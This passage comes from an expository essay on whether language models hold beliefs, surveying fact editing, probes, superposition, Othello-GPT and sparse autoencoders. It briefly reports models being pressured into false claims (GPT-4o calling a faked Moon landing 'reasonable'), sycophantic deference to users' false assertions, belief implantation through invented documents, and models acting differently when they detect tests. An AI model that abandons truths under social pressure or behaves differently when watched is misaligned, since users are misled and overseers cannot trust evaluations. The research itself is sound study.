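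Andy Clark, who coined the term "semantic transparency", used this kind of coarser description to answer Ramsey and colleagues. His example was NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to turn written English into speech sounds. Its designers, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg, grouped its hidden activation patterns by similarity and found that the patterns for vowels and consonants formed separate groups. Networks that started training with different random weights formed similar groups. In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell compared the distances between activation patterns in networks that classified colours, and found that networks with different input codes and numbers of hidden units arranged the colours in similar ways. So networks that share a belief might have a common feature after all in how their activation patterns relate to one another.

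Ramsey and colleagues had already considered whether a belief might be an activation pattern, but objected that patterns are too short-lived. Someone can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials while rarely thinking about it, but a network has only one overall pattern of activation at a time. Ramsey and colleagues also considered whether a belief might be a network's lasting disposition to produce a certain pattern. Dispositions last long enough, but they all depend on the same weights, so there seemed to be no way to say that one caused an answer while another stayed idle, as we can say of Clouseau's two beliefs.

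That objection works only if beliefs have to be separable causes, and Dennett denied that they do. He argued in 1991 that a pattern is real if it lets someone describe or predict things more briefly than by listing every detail. The points formula for the loan network is such a pattern, since it predicts the decisions even though no unit stores the formula or its five points for a missed repayment. If beliefs are like this formula, they can be real without being separate parts of the network.

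In his 1993 book *Associative Engines*, Clark adopted Dennett's view that everyday talk of belief makes no claim about what is inside the believer. Stich (1994) reviewed the book in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* and raised the familiar objection that a robot guided by an enormous lookup table would then count as a believer. Clark tried to exclude such cases by requiring that anyone who has a concept be able to recognise their own past mistakes in applying it and sometimes have conscious experiences that involve it. Stich replied that his cat could probably not meet the first requirement, although his family would insist that the cat has beliefs. He also thought that philosophers should research what ordinary people assume about belief instead of guessing.

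Another, empirical reply was that a network might store its facts in a hidden but separable form. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knows the system can still erase that sentence and no other. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding this kind of storage in a network would seriously undermine their argument, and left it to critics to find it. Researchers now have much better tools to search for it.

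### Two ways to add on a clock

Some of the clearest evidence about what lies behind a network's answers comes from modular addition, which is addition on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 plus 11 is 8. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add on a clock with 113 hours and worked out how it did so. The network places each number on a circle and combines the positions of two numbers so that their angles add up. It does this on several circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order. When the researchers removed the circles from the computation, the network stopped giving correct answers, whereas removing the rest did no harm.

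In *The Clock and the Pizza*, published the same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that other networks solve the problem differently. These networks also place the numbers on circles, but then take the midpoint between the two positions. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, like a straight cut across a pizza. The following table shows both methods for a single circle of radius 1, with 12 numbers placed in order at 30° intervals.

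| Numbers | Sum | Clock method: total angle | Pizza method: direction of midpoint | Distance of midpoint from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 240° | 120° | 0.87 |
| 2 and 6 | 8 | 240° | 120° | 0.50 |
| 9 and 11 | 8 | 240° | 300° | 0.87 |
| 4 and 6 | 10 | 300° | 150° | 0.87 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 240° | none | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | 300° | none | 0 |

Directions of 120° and 300° lie at opposite ends of the same line, so the pizza method gives 8 for both. The method fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. Real networks avoid this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

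Somebody who saw only the final answers could not tell which method a network used. The strength of the answers is more revealing. A pizza network favours the right answer less strongly when the midpoint is close to the centre, and Zhong and colleagues used this to tell the two kinds apart. They also found networks that ran several versions side by side. (Even detailed experiments on the inside of a network may fit more than one algorithm.)

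Nanda and colleagues' network also changed its method during training. At first it memorised the answers to the training examples and failed on other pairs. Much later it developed the circles and could add any two numbers. Its answers on the training examples were correct before and after the change.

Neither the clock network nor the pizza network has propositional modularity, because each uses the same few circles to produce every sum and has no separate item for "9 plus 11 is 8". But both contain parts with describable roles that explain their answers, which counts against the idea that a network without such items must be unreadable. Someone like Dennett can also count both networks as knowing that 9 plus 11 is 8, since that claim is about what they reliably do, whichever method they use.

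### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Facts about the world are more independent of each other than the answers to arithmetic problems, which all follow from a single rule. If the Eiffel Tower were moved to Rome, the Louvre would still be in Paris. So the closest thing to a direct test of propositional modularity is to change one fact inside a language model and see what else changes.

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, stored facts. Their method, causal tracing, has three stages:

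1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and record every activation. The model predicts "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the input for "Space Needle". "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring one recorded activation, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Restoring activations in the middle layers, at the last part of the subject's name, had an especially large effect. Meng and colleagues inferred that certain weights in those layers act as a memory that takes in a pattern for the subject and returns facts about it. They then devised a way to change what the memory returned for one subject by altering the weights in a single layer. After they edited the Eiffel Tower's location, the model wrote that the tower was across from St Peter's Basilica, although nobody had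 trained it to produce that sentence.

On a test set of false facts, the edits made the new answer more likely than the old one in every case, and in 96% of cases when the prompt was rephrased. For neighbouring subjects, such as other landmarks in the same city, the true answer was more likely than the new one in 75% of cases after the edit, compared with 78% before. The edits were quite specific, though slightly less so than changing a line in a list.

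A made-up example shows why some spillover is likely. Suppose a network represents each landmark with two activations, and one unit multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds the results. A positive total favours Paris and a negative one Rome. Both weights start at 5. An editor changes the first weight to −5 to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome.

| Landmark | Activations | Total before | Total after |
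|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 1 and 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Notre-Dame | 0.8 and 0.6 | 7 | −1 |
| Louvre | 0.6 and 0.8 | 7 | 1 |
| Arc de Triomphe | 0 and 1 | 5 | 5 |

The edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome also moves Notre-Dame there, because their patterns are similar. The Louvre stays in Paris, but by a smaller margin than before, and the Arc de Triomphe is unaffected because its pattern doesn't overlap with the tower's. Meng and colleagues chose their edits to disturb common patterns as little as possible, but a model that stores many more facts than it has units in a layer can't keep all their patterns from overlapping. On this picture, the degree of functional discreteness depends on how much the patterns overlap.

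In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether edits worked better in the layers that causal tracing had picked out, and found almost no relationship. They could often change a fact just as well by editing a layer where tracing had found little. This cast doubt on whether the earlier edits confirmed that tracing had found where the facts were.

In the three-input loan network, the applicant with a good income, a steady job and a missed repayment gets an output of 2, below the threshold of 2.5. The lender could approve her by raising the weight between A and the output from 2 to 2.2, which gives 2.8. He could also lower the weight between the missed repayment and B from 3 to 2, which gives 3. Either edit changes the decision on her application without changing the other seven decisions. The success of one edit therefore doesn't show that the edited weight contained the network's reason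 for refusing her.

Later studies tested whether editing one fact in a model also changed the facts that follow from it. A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also expect to find it in Italy and would give different directions to it. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested 5,000 edits in 2023 and found that related facts often failed to change. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues reported in the same year that edited models could usually state the new fact but often failed on questions that combined it with another fact. In 2024, Akshat Gupta and colleagues found that repeated editing made models gradually lose earlier edits and get worse at other tasks, and then suddenly break down.

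In 2025, Stewart Slocum and colleagues measured the "depth" of implanted beliefs, including whether they affected the model's answers in related tasks and persisted when challenged. Editing particular weights did poorly. Further training on many invented documents, written as if the false fact were true, often worked much better, except when the fact clashed with basic knowledge of the world. The method that came closest to changing a belief therefore didn't require locating it. These results fit Ramsey and colleagues' picture better than one in which beliefs are stored as a list of separate sentences, although facts in models are separate enough for a single edit to have a recognisable effect.

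### Predicting new answers from one number

If a belief is a pattern in behaviour, researchers can look for it without examining the model's internals. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether a model's answers about a case fit together as if they came from one degree of belief. The study used nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, and three kinds of case: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player is the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

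There were 500 cases of each kind, and each model answered 16 questions about every case. Three asked in different ways how likely something was. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Some of these 13 posed the same problem in different words. A model might be told to act if the probability was above one third, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to decide whether to take a bet that wins two points or loses one. Someone who maximises the expected score would choose the same way in all three.

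Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number between 0 and 1 lies behind all 16 answers, and that a higher number always makes the model more likely to act. Suppose, with made-up values, that the model's odds of recommending a test are four times the square of the odds it gives to disease. A belief of 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5, so the odds of recommending the test are 4 × 2.25 = 9, or a probability of 90%. A belief of 20% gives a probability of 20%. The formula must be restricted to simple, rising curves, because a single number could encode any behaviour if the formula were complicated enough.

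They then estimated the hidden number from one group of answers and used it to predict the others, on cases they had not used to fit the formulas. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for less capable models. Those models' answers also depended more on the wording, and they often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was described as a bet. Allowing a second hidden number or more flexible curves made no detectable difference. For the best models, asking for a probability captured over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

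This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to capable models helps predict such decisions, but it gives little evidence about whether the models have separate inner states. The loan network's points formula would also pass a test like this, and so would a lookup table that reproduced a model's answers to every prompt. Smolin and Wilder acknowledged that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. They also tested only single decisions about yes-or-no questions.

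Another of their experiments bears on Ramsey and colleagues' point that beliefs outlast activation patterns. Two models wrote several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case and gave several probabilities after each. About half the variation in these probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So part of what looks like a belief is fixed in the weights, and part arises during a particular conversation and ends with it.

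### Competing answers inside a model

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the conversational part from inside the models. They tested for one proposed indicator of consciousness, which requires that a system's beliefs guide its actions and that the system monitors those beliefs, but they did not claim that the models are conscious. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions that the models could answer correctly, along with a false suggestion. For example, a prompt might cite the BBC for the claim that New York is the capital of France, then ask what the capital is.

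The researchers copied activations from points in the model's reasoning about its answer into a separate run with the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x", replacing the activation for "x". If the text that followed mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present at that point. Their score is the share of points where Paris is present minus the share where New York is. If Paris were present at 70% of the points and New York at 25%, the score would be 0.45.

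| Condition | Median score, Gemma | Median score, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| False answer mentioned neutrally | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| False answer attributed to an unreliable source | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| False answer attributed to a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Mentioning the false answer had a much smaller effect than asserting it, so the measure isn't just detecting which words are in the prompt. To test whether these states affected the answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took an activation that encoded the losing candidate and added it to later steps of the reasoning. This shifted the final choice towards that candidate in 67 to 85% of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50% by chance. A shift counted as a success even if the model still gave the same answer, so the figures overstate how often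 the intervention changed the answer.

The models could also predict their own scores to some extent. After 30 labelled examples, they classified the score for one of the competing answers as low, medium or high, a task where chance accuracy is 33%. Gemma was right 39 to 48% of the time. Llama was right 46 to 54% of the time on factual questions, but barely better than chance on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun.

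These results show that identifiable states inside a model carry information about competing answers and influence which one it gives. It is less clear whether the states are beliefs. The method detects whether a state makes the model talk about Paris, but someone can think about Paris without believing it is the capital of France.

### Holding a belief under pressure

People don't usually give up the belief that the Earth is round because a friend asks them to. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) asked whether language models hold on to any of their claims in the same way. They used five claims: that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that people landed on the Moon, that evolution is true, that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026.

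Each conversation began with a false statement, which the model rejected. The researchers then applied a series of different pressures, choosing each based on the model's replies, but gave no evidence for the statement. In one conversation, they got a model to agree that it and the user were friends and that friends trust each other, then asked it to accept that Barcelona was the capital of Spain. In another, they got GPT-4o to concede that it had no real knowledge, only outputs of its training, then argued that it couldn't be sure about the Moon landing. GPT-4o replied that it was "reasonable" to accept that the landing was fake.

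Sokol and colleagues found ways to make the models abandon or suspend the five claims. They took this as evidence against calling the claims core beliefs, at least under the conditions they tested. The newer models took longer to change their answers, and some approaches that had worked on the older models failed on them.

This evidence is weaker than a failure rate would be, because the researchers were looking for a conversation that worked. One success among many attempts shows that a model can be talked out of a claim, but not how easily. The researchers also counted suspending judgment as abandoning the claim, although someone who suspends judgment after a philosophical argument about knowledge may be taking the argument seriously. As Sokol and colleagues acknowledged, the study doesn't show whether it is harder to talk a model out of "2 + 2 = 4" than out of a trivial fact.

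Their results are compatible with Smolin and Wilder's. A model may give consistent answers to 16 separate questions about a patient and still change its position over a long argument. Schwitzgebel describes belief as a cluster of tendencies. On his account, such a model has some of the tendencies that go with a belief but lacks the tendency to hold on to it.

### Whether inner methods need tests of behaviour

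A model that agrees that Barcelona is the capital of Spain may only be going along with its user. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argued that current methods for looking inside models can't distinguish this from belief. They criticised a common approach to propositional interpretability, which is Chalmers's (2025) term, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, for interpreting systems in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire. In this approach, researchers list what a belief is supposed to do, find an inner state that does those things, often with a probe (a small classifier trained on a network's activations), and conclude that the state is a belief.

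Friedman and Duede objected that an attitude other than belief, acceptance, can meet the same conditions. To accept a claim, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. Acceptances, like beliefs, guide behaviour and have to be fairly consistent. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to the next, while acceptances vary with what is practically at stake. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the evidence and the stakes and observe what the system does, so an inner state found in a single type of task could be either.

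When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues told Gemma to treat the user's input as authoritative, its median score fell from 0.45 in favour of the true answer to −0.49. A person given the same instruction might well answer "New York" without changing their mind about France. If the score measured belief, it arguably should not have fallen so far. It may instead measure acceptance, or which answer the model is about to give.

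Friedman and Duede recommended first studying how a model behaves in many contexts. They compared language models with weakly electric fish, which alter their electric fields when they meet. Scientists had to watch the fish catch prey to learn that signals across the whole body were mostly communication and that prey produced narrower ones. When they then used narrow signals in their experiments, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede proposed varying the prompts, the tools the model can use and the length of the preceding conversation. They wanted severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the property in question. They still thought research on inner mechanisms was worth pursuing, but as a smaller part of the work.

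The best reply is that behavioural tests have a matching weakness. The clock and pizza networks give the same answers by different methods, and a lookup table can reproduce any finite set of test results. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, a difficulty that Friedman and Duede themselves mentioned. Testing in more contexts reduces these problems, but nobody can test every context. Lee, Liu and colleagues argued in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that scores and accuracies are only snapshots of behaviour, and that interpretability could become a richer form of evaluation if people had reason to trust it.

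Researchers can vary the context and look inside a model at the same time. They could ask about the capital of France in a quiz, in a story set in an invented world and in a travel booking where a mistake costs money, and measure the same inner state each time. If the state for Paris stayed strong in the story while the model wrote that the capital was New York, that would be some evidence that the model was accepting a claim it did not believe. The answers alone would not show whether the model's belief had changed or whether it was accepting the claim only for the story.

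## Reading features from activations

To measure the state for Paris in a quiz, a story and a travel booking, researchers first have to find it. Its pattern is spread over thousands of units that also take part in other patterns. Most current methods for separating the patterns assume that a network's activations are sums of them. In this research, a feature is a property that the activations encode, such as the text being about Paris. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people also use "feature" for the pattern that encodes the property, and that this causes confusion. Here the pattern is called a direction.

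### Activations as weighted sums

The linear representation hypothesis holds that the activations in a layer have this form:

a = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + error

Here a is the list of activations for one input. Each d is a direction, a fixed list of numbers with one per unit. Each f is the strength of one feature in this input, and the error is the part of a that the features leave out.

The three-input loan network fits this equation closely. A good income adds 2 to hidden unit A and 1 to B, so its direction is (2, 1). A steady job has the direction (3, 2) and a missed repayment has (−1, 3). For the applicant with all three, the sum is (4, 6), which matches her activations exactly. The error is nonzero only for the applicant with a missed repayment and neither a good income nor a steady job. That applicant's sum is (−1, 3), but A can't go below zero, so the activations are (0, 3) and the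 error is (1, 0).

The idea became popular because of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network learns for words. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives numbers close to those for "queen". But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of embeddings solved 75% of such analogies in one test and less than 30% in a larger one. The survey also describes work on facts in two language models, where the link from a country to its capital was linear but the link from a company to its chief executive was not, apparently because training texts mention those pairs together less often.

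The strong version of the hypothesis is that networks represent every feature as a direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls this "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The weak version is that at least some features are directions. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version can hardly be tested, because a defender can dismiss any counterexample as not one of the "some". They recommend making a separate claim for each feature and naming the model, layer and data it applies to.

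### Three features in two units

The loan network stores three features in two units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "superposition" for storing more features than there are dimensions, which here are the units. The paper proposes superposition as an explanation of why single units in language models often respond to several unrelated things.

Three features fit most neatly into two units when their directions are 120° apart, as with (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature's strength, we multiply each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and add the products. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the activations are (1, 0). The reading for feature 1 is (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 1. The reading for feature 2 is (1 × −0.5) + (0 × 0.87) = −0.5, although feature 2 is absent. Feature 3 is also absent and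 also reads −0.5. These false readings are called interference. In general, each reading equals the feature's true strength minus half the total strength of the other two.

| True strengths of features 1, 2 and 3 | Activations | Readings | Readings with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
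| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, setting negative readings to zero removes all the interference. When two are present, their readings are too low, and a weak feature's reading can fall to zero. When all three are present at full strength, they cancel out and every reading is zero.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is independently present in one input in 100, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is present in half of all inputs, the figure is 57%. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small networks to represent five features with two units. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each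 was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. These were toy networks trained on artificial data, and the researchers said it was very unclear how far the results generalise.

Larger layers can store far more features. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) considered a layer that stores m features, with at most k present at once. They calculated that about k² log m units, up to a constant factor, are enough for every feature to be readable with a weighted sum. Going from 1,000 features to a million therefore only doubles this number of units, whereas doubling the number of features present at once roughly quadruples it. So a network whose units lack clear meanings may still have separate features, possibly many more than it has units.

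### Training a linear probe

If a researcher already knows which feature to look for, the simplest tool is a linear probe. For a yes-or-no property, it calculates:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b)))

Here w·a is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its own probe weight, b is a constant, and p is the probability that the property is present. To train the probe, the researcher runs the network on inputs with known labels and records the activations. Training then adjusts w and b to push p towards 1 where the property is present and towards 0 where it is absent. The network's own weights don't change. Finally, the researcher measures how often the probe is right on new inputs.

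A probe for missed repayments in the loan network could have the weights −1 for A and 1 for B, with b = −1. It then calculates B − A − 1, which is positive only for applicants with a missed repayment, so the probe is always right. Its weights, (−1, 1), differ from the feature's direction, (−1, 3). Garg and colleagues showed that the two can differ a great deal, as long as the probe responds only weakly to the directions of other features. In this example, a missed repayment raises the probe's total by 4, while a good income or a steady job lowers it by 1.

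High accuracy shows that the property can be recovered from that layer, but some of that accuracy may come from what the probe itself learned in training. A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs might recognise the word "walk" and have memorised that it is a verb. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random label, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, and the same kind of probe is trained on those labels. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Linear probes were more selective than similarly accurate probes with hidden layers.

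In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 percentage points below its score on real parts of speech. The paper questions whether this makes the method a bad probe, because its other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random-label control task is too unlike language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's label.

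Even a highly selective probe can find information that the network ignores. Suppose the lender adds a fourth input to the loan network, recording whether the applicant has a landline, and a hidden unit C that copies it. If the weight from C to the output is zero, a probe can read the landline input from C every time, but that input never affects a decision. A lender who relied on the probe might wrongly tell an applicant that her landline affected the decision. To find out whether it did, he would have to change C and see whether the output changed.

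### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known example of combining probes with such interventions uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They then trained probes with a hidden layer to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that these probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% on a copy of the network with random weights. Linear probes did much worse, which suggested that the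 network did not represent the board linearly.

The problem was the labels. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that when "mine" and "yours" replaced "black" and "white" as labels, linear probes were 90.8% accurate in the first layer and 99.5% accurate in the last. The direction for "mine" represents black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe can't use it to identify black discs on every turn.

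*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares these probes with a stricter baseline, the accuracy of guessing the board from where the players placed discs, without working out any colour changes. A linear probe for black and white was right 74.5% of the time, which was worse than the baseline. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was right 98.6% of the time, which closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

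To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations mid-game until their probe classified one square as having a different owner. If the network used its record of the board, its predictions should then fit the altered board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that the average number of errors in the predicted legal moves fell from 2.68 to 0.12. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the intervention in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) required only addition. To give a square to the current player, the researchers added a multiple of the direction for "mine" to the activations at every layer.

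This is strong evidence that the network has states that carry information about the board and that it uses them. Some philosophers explain content in these terms. But finding those states required the right concept. Somebody who used a linear probe to look only for black and white pieces would have wrongly concluded that the network kept no readable record of the board.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

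Researchers can't train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find features without labels, by rewriting activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It has an encoder and a decoder:

f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

The encoder turns the activations a into a list of strengths f, with one strength for each dictionary entry. Each entry has its own row of weights in W₁, and the ReLU sets negative strengths to zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that entry's direction, which is a column of W₂, and adds the results to get â, a reconstruction of the activations. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss:

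loss = |a − â|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises using many entries, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some versions drop the second part and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries.

The loss is lower for short descriptions, which are not always the ones we want. For example, with the three directions at 120° and a λ of 0.1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) when features 1 and 2 are both fully present. Describing them exactly with two entries of strength 1 adds 0.2 to the loss. If the dictionary had a fourth entry with the direction (0.5, 0.87), one entry of strength 1 would describe them exactly and add only 0.1. So if features 1 and 2 often occur together, training may add an entry for the pair, and the activations alone don't show whether they contain two features or one.

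The entries have no labels after training. To label one, researchers collect the passages of text on which it is strongest, and a person or another language model writes a description that fits them. They can test the label by using it to predict where the entry will be active in new text, or by increasing the entry's strength and observing what the model writes. It isn't always obvious what an entry's strength means. A text can't contain more or less "Golden Gate Bridge-ness", so *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests reading the strength of an entry for something like the bridge as how salient the bridge is for predicting the next word.

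A label can also suggest a general rule that has hidden exceptions. In 2024, David Chanin and colleagues found entries that seemed to mean "starts with S" but stayed inactive on particular words that start with S. For each of those words, an entry specific to that word represented the first letter instead.

### From the Golden Gate Bridge to negative results

In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a widely used commercial model. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its highest normal strength, the model described itself as the bridge. Other features were active on flattery, deception and security flaws in code.

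The dictionary of features extracted from Claude's activations was an incomplete account of what the model represents. About 65% of its 34 million entries were never active in a large sample of text. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them. Reconstructions from the dictionary left up to 35% of the variation in the activations unexplained.

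The unexplained part affects the model's predictions. Researchers at OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million entries on GPT-4 in the same year. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Joshua Engels and colleagues later found that about half of the error in such reconstructions could be predicted linearly from the original activations, so the error isn't just random noise.

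Training the same dictionary twice also gives different entries. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders with 131,000 entries on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The autoencoders shared about 30% of their features. If the lender used such a dictionary to tell an applicant which features led to her refusal, he might give her a different list after retraining it from another random start, even though the network and its decision had not changed.

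In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. A linear probe on the activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of messages it had not been trained on. A probe limited to one entry from the autoencoder's dictionary could not fit its training examples. One with about 20 entries did well on similar messages but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the dictionary on chat data closed about half the gap. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The test favoured ordinary probes, since the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples.

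A 2026 study by Anton Korznikov and colleagues raises a more basic doubt, about whether sparse autoencoders find a model's own features. The researchers built artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they knew which features the autoencoders should recover. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the features. On activations from real language models, the researchers compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which parts of the dictionary stayed random. A language model described the dictionary entries and tested how well its descriptions fitted. The partly random versions scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. Plausible labels are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary's entries match the model's own features.

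Williams and colleagues argue that there need not be one right list of features. One broad entry in the dictionary of a small sparse autoencoder often corresponds to several narrower entries in that of a larger one. Many researchers treat this as a failure to find the true features, but Williams and colleagues compare it to biology, where scientists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level. They would judge a dictionary by how well it helps people explain, predict and change what the model does.

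That is a good answer to the splitting of broad entries into narrow ones, but it doesn't address the other results. A description useful for one purpose still has to be true of the network. The random versions suggest that an entry can have a convincing label without reflecting anything the model learned, and DeepMind's test suggests that a dictionary can lose information that matters for the purpose at hand.

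*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) does without a dictionary and treats each unit as a reason for or against many claims at once. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, one unit might count for "this is a 3" with a strength of 2.36. To test these strengths, Hornischer and Leitgeb changed the 20 units that counted most strongly against the correct digit. The network then nearly always gave a different answer, except for the digit 1. Attempts to make it give one particular wrong digit succeeded about 60% of the time for most digits. This method doesn't require training a second network, but researchers must decide beforehand which claims to test.

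### Days of the week on a circle

Some representations are hard to list because they aren't single directions. Engels and colleagues found that several language models place the days of the week in order on a circle, much as the clock network places its numbers. With seven days, neighbours are 51.4° apart. If Monday is at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so we need to read both coordinates together to tell them apart.

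The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the circles. They grouped dictionary entries with similar directions, then plotted the activations that each group could reconstruct. Even if a list of the entries in such a group included good labels for every day, it would not show that Sunday is next to Monday, or that moving forward two days means turning by about 103°.

Engels and colleagues then tested models on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Moving the point on the circle from one day to another changed the answer accordingly. In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing all the activations for the day.

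Lee and colleagues count such circles as evidence against the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis. Their survey also lists spirals for numbers in addition problems and nested layers for a word's position in a text. A circle is only a mild exception, since it lies in a plane and linear probes can read its two coordinates. But a method that looks for one direction per concept can miss the shape the model uses to calculate.

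### Probabilities as points in a triangle

A shape can also represent uncertainty. Suppose a machine prints 0, then 1, then the result of a coin toss that is either 0 or 1, and repeats this for ever. It is always in one of three states, which we can call Zero, One and Toss after what it prints next. Somebody who starts reading at a random moment doesn't know the state, but can work out the probability of each from the digits. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use this example and call such a set of probabilities a belief state. The update has two steps:

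1. For each state, multiply its current probability by the chance that it prints the digit just seen, and move the result to the state that comes next.
2. Divide all the results by their total, so that they add up to 1.

At the start, each state has a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first digit is 1. Zero never prints 1, so it contributes nothing. One always prints 1 and leads to Toss, so Toss gets 1/3. Toss prints 1 half the time and leads to Zero, so Zero gets 1/6. The total is 1/2, and dividing by it gives 1/3 for Zero, 0 for One and 2/3 for Toss.

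| Digits so far | Zero | One | Toss | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
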